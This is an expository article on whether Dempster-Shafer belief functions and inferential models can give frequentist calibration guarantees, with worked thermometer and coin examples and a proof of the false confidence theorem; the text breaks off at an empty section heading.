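# Can belief functions and inferential models guarantee frequentist calibration?

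## Background: assertions, belief functions and two kinds of calibration

A belief function gives each statement a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the evidence supports it. Unlike probabilities, these numbers can be low for both a statement and its opposite, which leaves room for evidence that settles little either way. Arthur Dempster developed the underlying mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer built a general theory of evidence on it in 1976. Inferential models are a related, more recent approach. *Inferential models* (Martin and Liu, 2013) presents them as a way to turn data into degrees of belief about an unknown quantity without a prior, which is a probability distribution for the quantity chosen before the data come in. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (Cuzzolin, 2026) surveys these and several similar methods.

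Frequentist statistics judges a method by how often it would mislead people who used it repeatedly. A method is calibrated in this sense when its stated numbers agree with its error rates. This can mean that its 95% intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, or that it rarely gives a high degree of belief to a false statement. The first property does not guarantee the second, as an example with a single measurement shows.

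### A fixed unknown and a noisy reading

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions for the data, one for each possible value of an unknown parameter θ. For example, a thermometer's errors might follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If θ is the true temperature in degrees Celsius, the reading X is normal with mean θ and variance 1. Suppose the thermometer shows x = 1 and we want to know whether the temperature is above freezing.

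The temperature θ is fixed and only the thermometer's error is random, so "repeated sampling" means a long run of imagined readings taken at the same θ. An assertion is a statement that θ lies in a given set, such as "θ is above 0", "θ is between 0 and 2" or "θ equals 0". Each assertion is true or false regardless of the reading, which only changes what a person has reason to think. An epistemic probability expresses uncertainty about a fixed but unknown fact.

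The familiar way to get such an assignment is Bayes's rule with a flat prior, which treats all temperatures as equally likely beforehand. For a reading of 1, the posterior distribution is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and it gives "θ is above 0" a probability of 0.841. Ronald Fisher's fiducial argument, from the 1930s, reaches the same distribution without a prior. In Cuzzolin's account, one continues to treat the error as a standard normal draw after seeing the reading. Both assignments are additive, meaning that belief in an assertion and belief in its negation sum to one, so "θ is at or below 0" must get the remaining 0.159.

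Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, defines an inferential model as any rule that takes the data and the statistical model, perhaps with further inputs, and returns a degree of belief for every assertion about θ. These degrees of belief may be additive or non-additive.

### Belief and plausibility from a random set

The reading satisfies 1 = θ + e, where e is the error that actually occurred. Knowing e would give θ exactly, but we know only the distribution e came from, which the model specifies. The fiducial argument in effect uses a single draw Z from that distribution as a guess for e. Because the distribution is continuous, Z has probability zero of equaling e exactly. Martin and Liu instead draw Z and use the set of all errors between −|Z| and |Z| as the guess. Subtracting those errors from the reading gives an interval for θ from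 1 − |Z| to 1 + |Z|.

This interval is a random set. Belief in an assertion is the probability that the random set falls wholly inside it. Plausibility is one minus the belief in the negation, or the probability that the random set overlaps the assertion. Dempster's and Shafer's constructions use the same definitions but different random sets. For "θ is above 0", the interval lies wholly above 0 when |Z| is less than 1, which happens with probability 0.683. It never lies wholly below 0, because it always contains 1. So the assertion has belief 0.683 and plausibility 1. The table compares a few such pairs with the flat-prior posterior.

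| Assertion, after a reading of 1 | Flat-prior probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ is above 0 | 0.841 | 0.683 | 1 |
| θ is at or below 0 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.317 |
| θ is between 0 and 2 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 1 |
| θ is above 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 |
| θ equals 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.317 |
| θ differs from 0 by more than 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.632 | 1 |

The beliefs in "θ is above 0" and its negation sum to 0.683, and the remaining 0.317 goes to neither. In the row for "θ is above 1", the posterior gives the assertion and its negation 0.5 each, as it would for a fair coin, but the belief function gives both 0 because a reading of exactly 1 is no evidence for either.

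The random intervals all have the same centre, so of any two the shorter lies inside the longer. Belief functions built from nested sets like these are consonant, and they have a convenient property: the plausibility of single points determines everything else. The function that gives the plausibility of each single value is the plausibility contour. Here it is

> pl(θ) = 2(1 − Φ(|x − θ|)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The contour equals 1 at the reading itself, falls to 0.317 at a distance of one degree and to 0.05 at a distance of 1.96. The plausibility of an assertion is the highest value of the contour inside it, and the belief is one minus the highest value outside it. Outside "θ is above 0" the contour is highest at 0, where it is 0.317, and that gives the belief of 0.683 again. A probability distribution works differently: it adds up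 density over the whole set, so wide assertions tend to collect more of it. Under a consonant belief function, width as such counts for nothing.

Consonance limits what a belief function can express. Cella and Martin (2023) point out in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* that an assertion with plausibility below 1 must have belief 0, so any doubt about it rules out support for it. They accept that this would be wrong for some kinds of evidence, but for statistics they follow Shafer, who thought nested sets well suited to evidence that an effect supplies about its cause.

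The values of θ with contour plausibility above 0.05 run from −0.96 to 2.96, which is the standard 95% interval for a normal mean and also the middle 95% of the flat-prior posterior. The interpretation differs, though. *Conditional inferential models*, the sequel to *Inferential models* but released earlier as a 2012 preprint, stresses that each value in a plausibility region is individually plausible, whereas an ordinary confidence interval carries no information about any particular value inside it. The contour also links beliefs to intervals, since the belief of 0.683 in "θ is above 0" is the level of the widest contour interval above 0, which runs from 0 to 2.

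### Four guarantees

Write Pθ for probability over repeated readings when the true value is θ, and α for a small number such as 0.05. Interval coverage at one level is the condition that the interval C(X) satisfies

> Pθ{C(X) contains θ} ≥ 1 − α, for every θ.

The thermometer interval meets the coverage requirement exactly at α = 0.05, because X lies within 1.96 of θ in 95% of readings, whatever θ is. The 95% describes the intervals produced over repeated readings, and Cuzzolin repeats the standard warning that it does not mean the particular interval from −0.96 to 2.96 contains the temperature with probability 95%. Coverage at one level also does not assign a number to the assertion "θ is above 0".

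Validity does concern such numbers. In the definition of Martin and Liu, an inferential model is valid for an assertion A if

> Pθ{Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α} ≤ α, for every θ outside A and every α.

When an assertion A is false, belief in A may reach 0.95 in at most 5% of data sets, 0.8 in at most 20%, and so on. Equivalently, a true assertion may only rarely get low plausibility. An additive posterior can pass this test for particular assertions. Suppose the temperature θ is exactly 0, so "θ is above 0" is only just false. The assertion's posterior probability under a flat prior reaches 0.95 when the reading is at least 1.645, which happens in 5% of readings, the maximum allowed. The consonant belief reaches 0.95 only when the reading is at least 1.96, which happens in 2.5% of readings.

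The assertion in the last row of the table, "θ differs from 0 by more than 0.1", is false if the temperature is again 0. A normal distribution with variance 1 cannot put more than about 0.08 of its probability on an interval 0.2 wide, so the flat-prior posterior gives this false assertion a probability of at least 0.92 after every possible reading. Validity allows that in at most 8% of readings. The consonant belief reaches 0.92 in about 6% of them. The two methods still report the same 95% intervals, which cover θ in exactly 95% of readings. They differ only in how they get from intervals to a number for an assertion, where the posterior adds up density and the consonant belief takes a maximum.

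One could object that nobody asks whether a temperature is within a tenth of a degree of freezing, and that a method need only be valid for the questions people do ask. Martin grants this for an analyst with one question in hand. The case for demanding

> Pθ{Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α} ≤ α, for every A, every θ outside A and every α

rests on the position of someone who writes software for strangers. Software that returns a belief for any assertion will meet assertions its author never thought of, and unless the author lists the unsafe ones, the resulting errors are the author's responsibility. There is a middle course. Martin (2022), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results*, allows validity relative to a restricted collection of assertions, but warns against using this to tailor a method so narrowly that it is useless for anything else.

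That paper also raises a problem that validity for each assertion separately does not obviously solve. An analyst may look at the data first and choose the assertion afterwards. The flat-prior posterior shows what can go wrong. It is valid for every assertion of the form "θ is above c" or "θ is below c" with c chosen in advance. But an analyst who sees the reading and then picks the more promising direction can go wrong on both sides. The chance that some false one-sided assertion gets a probability of 0.95 or more is 10%, double the permitted rate. Protection against this requires a bound on all the false assertions at once:

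> Pθ{Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α for some A that does not contain θ} ≤ α, for every θ and every α.

This looks hard to verify, since the number of false assertions is infinite. It reduces to one of them. Every false assertion is contained in the largest false assertion, "θ is anything but its true value", and belief never decreases when an assertion grows. So some false assertion reaches belief 1 − α exactly when that largest one does, and its belief is one minus the contour at the true value. The condition is therefore the same as strong validity:

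> Pθ{pl(θ) ≤ α} ≤ α, for every θ and every α.

The thermometer contour satisfies it, because the distribution of |X − θ| is the same for every θ. The contour's value at the true temperature is 0.05 or less in exactly 5% of readings, which are the readings whose 95% interval misses the true temperature. Cella and Martin conclude that an analyst can choose each question based on the last answer, and the probability that at least one false assertion gets belief of 0.95 or more is still at most 5%.

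Strong validity implies the other properties: the intervals read off the contour have coverage at every level, and validity holds for each assertion, alone or in any collection. The weaker properties are only partially ordered. The flat-prior posterior has perfect coverage but is not valid for the assertion "θ differs from 0 by more than 0.1", and validity for a single assertion places no condition on intervals.

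The literature disagrees on whether validity for all assertions is weaker than strong validity. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, calls strong validity the stronger property. Raner (2026), in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*, treats the two as equivalent when the parameter is fixed and there is no prior information, and for that setting Raner is right. Validity for all assertions covers every assertion of the form "θ equals c", and applied to those assertions it is the contour condition. The two properties differ when the collection of assertions leaves out single points, as with the one-sided assertions above. They also differ when the unknown is random, either because partial prior information exists or because the target is a future observation, as in Cella and Martin (2021), *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems*. A continuous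 random target equals any point named in advance with probability zero, so a guarantee about each point separately is empty, and the guarantee for data-chosen assertions has to be established separately.

### Why α appears twice

Each validity formula uses α twice. Inside the braces, it determines which beliefs count as high, and outside, it bounds how often a false assertion may receive a high belief. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) describes this as two notions of "small" tied together by a common threshold, and argues that this tie gives the numbers a meaningful interpretation.

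Belief and error rate belong on one scale if, as Martin's 2025 review argues, a probability of 0.1 means the same thing to a given person whether it concerns tomorrow's weather or an unknown parameter. A weaker requirement would be that belief in a false assertion rarely exceeds some threshold that varies with the assertion. Martin's 2019 paper illustrates the problem with this. The website FiveThirtyEight put Donald Trump's chance of winning the 2016 election at 0.28, and readers took that as a prediction of defeat. The same 0.28 for one particular set of predictors, out of the huge number of sets a regression could use, would be strong support. If the threshold varies, a reader can't tell whether a belief of 0.95 is high. The paper concedes that the particular scale is a convention, adopted because it is familiar. People assume that rain follows a 10% forecast about one time in ten, and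 would be baffled by a forecaster who never went above 10%.

With the common α, a belief of 0.95 supports the Fisher-style inference that either the assertion is true or the data belong to a class that occurs at most 5% of the time when the assertion is false. *Conditional inferential models* notes that without validity, nothing justifies interpreting a belief of 0.9 on the usual frequency scale, as a bet that wins nine times in ten.

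### Validity without information

The vacuous belief function satisfies all of these requirements trivially. Whatever the data, it gives belief 0 and plausibility 1 to every assertion except the assertion that θ has some value. Its random set is always the whole range of θ. The belief function is strongly valid because no false assertion ever gets any belief. Its 95% interval is the entire line, with 100% coverage.

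In their work on prediction, Cella and Martin use the vacuous belief function when there are too few observations for their method to be defined. The most direct Bayesian treatment of ignorance also leads to it. Martin recalls in a review that starting from all possible priors and updating each by Bayes's rule gives the vacuous belief function again, so nothing is learned.

Many valid belief functions lie between the vacuous function and the contour above. Widening the interval from 1 ± |Z| to 1 ± 10|Z| keeps the belief function strongly valid, but lowers belief in "θ is above 0" after a reading of 1 from 0.683 to 0.080. Raner describes the valid models for a given problem as ranging from nearly vacuous to highly informative. Validity limits error, and a second criterion, which this literature calls efficiency, measures how much a method can conclude within that limit. There is a tradeoff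 between the two. Martin notes that the only way to stop false assertions from ever receiving high belief is to refuse to learn from data.

### A truth that is never revealed

A weather service can test its forecasts by checking whether it rained the next day. Martin explains that inference about parameters is harder to check than prediction. If a model gives practically zero probability to an event named in advance, and the event happens, the model is wrong. Inference about a parameter θ has no such test, because θ is never observed and a better instrument would only give a tighter estimate. Yet every validity formula refers to whether the assertion is false. A laboratory that has issued a belief of 0.95 about each of a thousand different parameters usually cannot tell which of those beliefs were wrong.

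The remaining checks are indirect and use a stipulated value of θ. We can compute the distribution of belief mathematically for each possible θ, or we can choose a value, simulate data from it and count the errors. Either way, the result holds only for the assumed model. If the thermometer's errors had variance 4 instead of 1, the same formula would still produce intervals labelled 95%, but they would contain the true temperature only about 67% of the time, and we could not detect the problem from a single reading. Simulation can expose a failure of validity, but a computer can try only finitely many values of θ and assertions. Validity is a claim about all of them, so establishing it requires an exact calculation or a proof.

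## Exact calculations on Dempster's and Shafer's belief functions

The two oldest ways of turning data into a belief function are Dempster's, from a series of papers published between 1966 and 1968, and Shafer's, from the 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. Both are simple enough to check by exact calculation, and both satisfy the validity condition for some assertions but fail it badly for others.

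### Dempster's random set

Fisher's fiducial argument needs continuous data. With a count, such as the number of successes in ten trials, knowing the chance element no longer determines a single value of θ. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) describes Dempster's work in the 1960s as an attempt to solve this problem. *New Methods for Reasoning Towards Posterior Distributions Based on Sample Data* (Dempster, 1966) solves it by accepting a set of values of θ instead of one value, and upper and lower probabilities instead of single probabilities.

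In the notation of Martin, Zhang and Liu (2010), whose *Dempster-Shafer Theory and Statistical Inference with Weak Beliefs* reviews the method, the model becomes an equation

> X = a(θ, U),

where U is an auxiliary variable that nobody observes but whose distribution we know. For the thermometer, U is the error and the equation adds it to θ. Once the data x are in, the analyst keeps the same distribution for U, which Dempster called continuing to believe it. Each possible value u then picks out the set M(u) of all θ that satisfy x = a(θ, u), and a random U makes this a random set. Some values of u may fit no θ at all. Dempster discards those and rescales:

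> Bel(A) = P{M(U) is nonempty and lies inside A} / P{M(U) is nonempty}.

In the thermometer example, each error corresponds to exactly one temperature, so the random set is a single point and the belief function is again the flat-prior posterior. The result is different when the data are counts.

### Seven successes in ten trials

Suppose θ is the probability of success in each of ten independent trials. We can generate the data by drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 for each trial and counting the trial as a success if the number is at most θ. If seven trials succeed, θ must be at least as large as the seven numbers drawn for the successes and smaller than the three drawn for the failures. So θ lies between the 7th and 8th smallest of the ten numbers, and the interval between them is Dempster's random set.

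The belief in "θ is above 0.5" is the chance that this interval lies wholly above 0.5. This requires at most six of the ten numbers to fall below 0.5, which has the same probability as at most six heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, 848/1024 or 0.828. The interval overlaps the assertion when at most seven numbers fall below 0.5, so the plausibility is 968/1024, or 0.945. The negation has belief 56/1024, or 0.055, and the remaining 0.117 is assigned to neither the assertion nor its negation. A flat prior gives "θ is above 0.5" a probability of 0.887, between the belief and the plausibility.

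The belief is a familiar quantity in disguise. A one-sided p-value for θ = 0.5 is the probability, if θ were 0.5, of a count at least as high as the one observed. Here that is the chance of seven or more heads, 176/1024 or 0.172, and the belief of 0.828 is one minus it. The same holds for any cutoff c and any count x:

> Bel(θ > c) = 1 − P{count is x or more, if θ = c}.

Belief in "θ is above c" is therefore calibrated, because it reaches 1 − α only when the p-value is α or less. If θ equals c, that happens in at most a fraction α of samples, and if θ is smaller, high counts are even rarer. By symmetry, belief in "θ is below c" is calibrated too.

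The uncommitted probability keeps Dempster's belief within the 5% limit here. Suppose θ is exactly 0.5, so that "θ is above 0.5" is only just false. After eight successes, the flat-prior probability of the assertion is 0.967. Eight or more successes occur in 5.5% of samples, so the flat-prior probability exceeds 0.95 slightly more often than the limit allows. Dempster's belief is 0.945 after eight successes and exceeds 0.95 only after nine or more, which occur in about 1% of samples.

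Dempster (2007) worked a similar example in *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians*. A supplier advertises 16 defective items per batch of 1,000, and the first batch has 24. If defects follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, the p-value against a rate of 16 is 0.0367. People often read such a number as the probability that the advertised rate is right. Dempster called this reading half right, because 0.9633 is the belief that the true rate is above 16, but the 0.0367 splits into 0.0223 for "below 16" and 0.0144 for "don't know". *Estimating Limits from Poisson Counting Data Using Dempster–Shafer Analysis* (Edlefsen, Liu and Dempster, 2009) later applied the Poisson construction to the "Banff upper limits challenge", a benchmark problem with three Poisson counts, and reported that it compared favorably with other approaches. An upper limit on a rate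 is a one-sided question, which the construction handles well.

### The assertion that θ is not 0.5

Problems begin with assertions about exact values. After seven successes, the random interval contains 0.5 when exactly seven of the ten numbers fall below 0.5. So the plausibility of "θ equals 0.5" is the binomial probability of seven successes at θ = 0.5, which is 120/1024, or about 0.117. The belief in "θ is not 0.5" is therefore 0.883. In general, the plausibility of a single value of θ is the probability of the observed count at that value.

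When θ is 0.5, even the most likely count, five, has probability only 0.246. The false assertion "θ is not 0.5" therefore gets belief of at least 0.754 in every sample, although validity allows belief that high in at most 24.6% of samples. Belief reaches 0.95 when there are at most two or at least eight successes, which happens in 10.9% of samples, about twice the 5% that validity allows.

More data make this worse, because the probability spreads over more counts. With 1,000 trials, no single count has a probability above 0.026 at θ = 0.5, so the belief that a fair coin is unfair is at least 0.97, whatever the outcome.

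Dempster noticed the effect and did not regard it as an error. In the supplier example, 1,680 defective items in 100 batches give "the rate is not 16" a belief of 0.9986, although the p-value is 0.0241, not much lower than before. Dempster called this paradoxical at first sight but took it to mean only that the data support no precise value among a continuous infinity of them. That is a fair remark about precise values, but a person who reads 0.9986 as strong evidence from these batches will be misled. If the rate is exactly 16, nearly 5% of such samples have counts at least this far from 1,600, and belief reaches 0.9986 in all of them, whereas calibration would permit this in at most 0.14% of samples.

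As a remedy, Dempster proposed replacing "sharp" hypotheses, which name one value, with "dull" ones, which name a range, such as 15 to 17 defects per thousand. With 1,680 defects in 100 batches, the dull hypothesis has belief 0.681 and its negation 0.311, which looks sensible. But with a single batch and a true rate of 16, the false assertion that the rate lies outside 15 to 17 gets belief of at least 0.70 whatever the count, because the range is narrow compared with the sampling error. A user would have to know which ranges are wide enough, and the belief function doesn't indicate which ones are.

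A less conspicuous problem is that the model does not determine the equation. Zhang and Liu, in *Dempster-Shafer Inference with Weak Beliefs*, rewrite the binomial model with one uniform variable instead of ten. Both versions agree on every one-sided assertion and every single value, but for "θ is between 0.5 and 0.8" after seven successes, Dempster's equation gives belief 0.513 and Zhang and Liu's gives 0.506. The gap is small here, but Denœux (2022), in *Likelihood-based belief function*, considers this non-uniqueness a fundamental objection because U is unobservable and so cannot be used to determine which equation is right.

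### Dempster's rule of combination

Dempster's calculus also includes a rule for combining evidence from different sources, introduced in the 1967 paper *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*. The rule intersects each possible set from one belief function with each possible set from the other, and gives each intersection the product of the two sets' probabilities. It then adds up the probabilities of equal intersections. Pairs that contradict each other have an empty intersection, and their total probability is called the conflict. The rule drops the conflict and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

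In Shafer's simplest illustration, two independent witnesses report the same event, and we take them to be reliable with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7. The chance that neither is reliable is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so belief in the event is 0.94. When Dempster's rule combines an ordinary prior distribution with an input from a sample, it gives the usual Bayesian posterior.

The binomial belief function itself comes from Dempster's rule. A success implies only that θ is at least U, so its random set runs from U to 1. A failure's random set runs from 0 to U. With seven successes and three failures, the sets have a common intersection only if all seven numbers from the successes lie below all three from the failures, which happens in one of 120 arrangements. The rule discards the other 119/120 as conflict, leaving the interval between the 7th and 8th ordered numbers.

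This decomposition shows that Dempster's rule does not preserve calibration. For a single trial, the contour at the true θ equals θ after a success and 1 − θ after a failure, so it is α or less with probability at most α for every α below one half. When the rule combines ten such trials, this condition fails at α = 0.05, as the 10.9% above shows. The belief that a coin is unfair is 0 before any toss, 0.5 after one toss whichever way the coin lands, and at least 0.754 after ten tosses.

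The rule also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, or "entirely distinct" in Shafer's phrase. Critics objected that the theory does not formally define this. Shafer replied that Bayesian conditioning rests on an equally intuitive judgement, that the way a fact was learned is irrelevant to the uncertainties already being considered. He may be right, but his reply concerns when to use the rule. It does not explain the loss of calibration in the ten trials above, which are independent by any standard.

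### Shafer's likelihood-based belief function

John Aitchison pointed out another oddity when Dempster presented a paper to the Royal Statistical Society in 1968. An observation that is equally probable under two hypotheses can still change their upper and lower probabilities, as if it had reduced the uncertainty about them. Denis Lindley raised the same point at a meeting in 1973. Shafer conceded it and suggested that a simpler method might be preferable. He presented that method in chapter 11 of his 1976 book.

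It starts from the likelihood L(θ), which is the probability of the observed data as a function of θ, or its density if the data are continuous. Shafer divides the likelihood by its largest value and uses the result as the contour of a consonant belief function:

> pl(θ) = L(θ) / max L.

With seven successes in ten trials, the likelihood is highest at θ = 0.7, and at θ = 0.5 it is 0.439 times its maximum. So "θ equals 0.5" has plausibility 0.439, and "θ is above 0.5" has belief 0.561 and plausibility 1. For the thermometer, the contour is exp(−(x − θ)²/2). After a reading of 1, it gives "θ is above 0" a belief of 0.393, below the 0.683 from the random interval.

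Dempster's contour for the same ten trials is also proportional to the likelihood, but its highest value is only 0.267, so even the best-fitting θ looks implausible. Shafer's version rescales the contour so that its maximum is 1 and replaces the random intervals with nested ones. This considerably affects the belief in "θ is not 0.5", the assertion that was a problem for Dempster's method. The table gives the belief in this assertion for each count, along with how often the count occurs when θ is 0.5.

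| Successes in ten | Chance if θ = 0.5 | Belief, Dempster | Belief, likelihood-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.246 | 0.754 | 0 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.410 | 0.795 | 0.182 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.234 | 0.883 | 0.561 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.088 | 0.956 | 0.854 |
| 1 or 9 | 0.020 | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| 0 or 10 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The likelihood-based belief reaches 0.95 in about 2% of samples, within the 5% that validity allows. But it reaches 0.999 in 0.2% of samples, above the allowed 0.1%.

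Shafer gave no formal justification for the method in 1976. Larry Wasserman supplied one in 1990 for parameters with finitely many possible values, and Denœux later derived the method in general from three requirements. First, the belief function should depend on the data only through the likelihood. Second, combining it with a prior by Dempster's rule should give the Bayesian posterior. Third, it should be the least committed, or least informative, belief function that meets the first two requirements. The second requirement makes the contour proportional to the likelihood. The third makes the contour as high as possible, with a maximum of 1, and makes the random sets nested.

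The first requirement, the likelihood principle, is in tension with calibration. If the experimenter had planned to continue until the third failure, and it had come at the tenth trial, the likelihood would have the same shape, so the likelihood-based belief in "θ is above 0.5" would still be 0.561. The p-value would fall from 0.172 to 0.090, because a different plan makes different results possible. Error rates depend on the plan, so a method that ignores the plan can guarantee a given rate only by being cautious enough for all plans.

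Shafer's likelihood method also conflicts with Dempster's rule. For a single trial, Shafer's belief function and Dempster's are the same. Combining the ten single-trial belief functions by Dempster's rule gives "θ is above 0.5" a belief of 0.828, whereas computing the likelihood from all ten trials together gives 0.561. According to Denœux, Shafer later rejected the likelihood method for this reason. Shafer, however, recalls that the 1982 paper in question kept the method, "for all its shortcomings", for cases where the evidence behind the model is scanty. Denœux responds that one could just as well doubt Dempster's rule. Multiplying the contours and rescaling would make the two calculations agree, though Denœux admits that nobody has convincingly explained why Dempster's rule should be wrong here.

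### Several parameters at once

The likelihood-based belief function has a worse problem than any of these when there are many parameters. Suppose there are d thermometers in d different rooms, each with normal errors of variance 1, and θ is the list of the d true temperatures. The contour is

> pl(θ) = exp(−D²/2),

where D² is the sum of the squared differences between readings and temperatures. At the true θ, D² is the sum of d squared standard normal errors, which has a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom. The plausibility of the truth is 0.05 or less when D² is at least 5.99, since exp(−5.99/2) is 0.05. Strong validity requires this to happen in at most 5% of samples.

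| Number of parameters | Chance that the truth has plausibility 0.05 or less |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.307 |
| 10 | 0.816 |

The method is more cautious than necessary with one parameter and exactly calibrated with two. The two-parameter result holds for every α because a chi-square variable with two degrees of freedom exceeds −2 log α with probability exactly α. Calibration fails with more than two parameters. With ten rooms, the region of plausibility above 0.05 misses the true temperatures in 82% of samples, and in all of those samples the false assertion "the temperatures are not these ten values" gets belief of at least 0.95.

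Dividing by the maximum causes this. The best-fitting θ matches the readings exactly, including all ten errors, so the true θ looks poor by comparison. Each extra parameter adds another error to fit, but the threshold for implausibility stays at 0.05. A likelihood ratio test accounts for the number of parameters through the chi-square distribution, but this belief function makes no such adjustment.

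Denœux notes that with many independent observations, the contour of most models is close to the normal form, so these rates apply approximately to other models with the same number of parameters. Assertions about one room at a time avoid the calibration problem, because maximizing the plausibility over the other nine rooms' temperatures gives the same contour as a single thermometer. Dempster's method also has trouble in high dimensions. Martin and colleagues observe that a random draw of many errors will almost never be close to the errors that actually occurred, so a sharp assertion about a long list of parameters gets a plausibility near zero even when it is true.

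### What belief functions were meant to do

Whether these results count against the methods depends partly on what the methods were meant to do. In the introduction to his 1966 paper, reprinted in *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (Yager and Liu, 2007), Dempster hoped to break a "serious deadlock" between Bayesians and statisticians who rely on repeated sampling, and placed the new methods close to Fisher's viewpoint. For normal data, his model assumes only that the differences between the observations and θ follow the normal law. It drops the usual assumption, needed for every validity formula, that the observations themselves follow a distribution at a fixed θ. Forty years later Dempster went further and wrote that physical randomness has no place in interpreting these probabilities, which measure one's evidence for an assertion, one's evidence against it,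 and what one doesn't know.

Shafer wanted a theory for evidence of any kind. One of his favorite examples was a farmhouse in Kansas, where he used hints from the ceiling, the crawl space and conversations with neighbors to judge which of two rooms was the original building. This problem has no statistical model and no sample to repeat. To give the numbers a meaning, Shafer compared evidence to a message in a randomly chosen code. A belief of 0.8 in an assertion means that the evidence is as strong as a message that implies the assertion under codes with a total probability of 0.8. By the 1980s he doubted that evidence ever justifies a parametric model. Denœux's three requirements do not mention repeated samples either.

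On these terms, error rates are a separate question. But the fair coin result can still seem odd to someone who isn't a frequentist. The theory is appealing because it separates evidence from ignorance, yet under Dempster's method, belief that the coin is unfair rises from 0 before any tosses to at least 0.754 after ten, whatever the results.

Other researchers wanted long-run guarantees from the start. *Frequency-Calibrated Belief Functions*, a review of their work, separates these methods from those that amount to Bayesian inference without a prior. Martin and colleagues suspect that the lack of such guarantees is one reason belief functions spread through engineering and computer science but not statistics. Their remedy, like Martin and Liu's treatment of the thermometer, replaces the single draw of U with a larger random set. Zhang and Liu recommend surrounding each draw with an interval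 that holds half the probability. This set is not symmetric about zero error, but it gives the same plausibility contour for the thermometer.

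## The proof that ordinary probabilities cannot be calibrated for every assertion

As the coin example showed, Dempster's method can give high belief to a false assertion no matter what the data are. Ordinary probability distributions have a similar problem whenever the unknown quantity varies continuously, and choosing a better prior does not remove it. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) proved this in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* while trying to explain why poor tracking data made satellites look safe from collision.

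### The false confidence theorem

The theorem covers every method that turns data x into an additive belief function with a density. Belief in an assertion is then the area under the density curve over that assertion, or the corresponding volume if there are several parameters. The method may be Bayesian, fiducial or something else. The theorem assumes that θ ranges over a continuous set, such as a line or a plane, and that the density has a finite peak for practically every data set. Then for every true value θ, and for any α and p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a false assertion A with

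> Pθ{Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α} ≥ p.

Validity would limit this probability to α. With α = 0.01 and p = 0.99, some false assertion gets belief of at least 0.99 in at least 99% of samples, when validity would allow this in at most 1%. The assertion is the same in all those samples, so this is a different problem from choosing a question after seeing the data.

The proof is short. Fix θ, α and p.

1. A density with peak height h cannot put much belief on a small set. Belief in a set B is at most h times the size of B, meaning its length, area or volume.
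2. The peak height varies with the data. Since it is finite for practically every data set, there is a number η that it exceeds in at most a fraction 1 − p of samples.
3. Let B be a neighbourhood of the true θ with size α/η. In at least a fraction p of samples, belief in B is at most η × α/η = α.
4. Let A be everything outside B. A is false, because θ lies in B. By additivity, belief in A is one minus belief in B, so it is at least 1 − α in those same samples.

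Only the last step uses additivity. A non-additive method can also give B little belief, but it need not hand the remainder to A.

In the thermometer model, the flat-prior posterior has a peak height of 0.399 after every reading, so the result holds in all samples. When θ is 0, the false assertion "θ lies outside −0.1 to 0.1" therefore has a probability of at least 0.920 whatever the reading. Narrowing the interval around 0 to a width of 0.125 raises this minimum to 0.95, and a width of 0.025 raises it to 0.99. More data do not help, because the average of 100 readings gives a posterior with a peak ten times as high, and an interval a tenth as wide then produces the same minimum.

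Step 2 matters when the peak height depends on the data. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, study observations spread uniformly between 0 and an unknown θ, with a standard default prior proportional to 1/θ. After a single observation x, the posterior density has a peak height of 1/x, which has no upper limit. If θ is 1, the peak height exceeds 20 in only 5% of samples. With α = 0.05 and p = 0.95, the proof gives a neighbourhood 0.0025 wide, which is far narrower than necessary. By direct calculation, the posterior probability of the interval from 0.975 to 1.025 never exceeds 0.05, and that of the interval from 0.7 to 1.3 never exceeds 0.462. An analyst who accepted the more probable of "θ is between 0.7 and 1.3" and its negation would therefore be wrong in every sample.

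### Finite parameter sets and point masses

Assuming a finite peak simplifies the proof but is not necessary. Martin states the theorem for any distribution with a density in the 2025 review, and a small change to the proof shows why this works. As B shrinks towards θ, belief in B shrinks towards the belief in the single value θ, which is zero. So for each data set, belief in B eventually falls below α, and the share of data sets for which this has happened rises towards 1. The essential condition is that no single parameter value has positive belief.

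A parameter with finitely many possible values does not meet this condition, because the smallest neighbourhood of the true value is the value itself, which can have a lot of belief. Suppose we know that the temperature θ is either 0 or 1. After a reading x, let belief in "θ is 1" be Φ(x) and belief in "θ is 0" be 1 − Φ(x), so that the two sum to one. If θ is 0, then Φ(X) is uniformly distributed, so belief in the false assertion reaches 0.95 in exactly 5% of readings. If θ is 1, belief in "θ is 0" reaches 0.95 in 0.4% of readings. For every other α, belief in a false assertion reaches 1 − α in at most a fraction α of readings, so this additive belief function is valid for every assertion about θ.

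Having only finitely many possible values doesn't guarantee that such a method exists, let alone that the usual one is calibrated. If the possible temperatures form a grid with steps of 0.01 and equal prior weights, the posterior never gives any grid point a probability above about 0.004, so the false assertion that θ differs from its true value always gets a probability of at least about 0.996.

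A distribution on a continuous range can also put positive probability on a single value. In *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution*, Lee and Lee (2023) analyse such a distribution for the length of an unknown vector, with a point mass at zero. If the true length is zero, every false assertion excludes the point mass, and belief in that assertion is calibrated. Other lengths don't have this protection. For example, if the true length is 1, the false assertion "the length is not 1" has belief 1 in every sample, as Lee and Lee acknowledge.

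### The triviality objection

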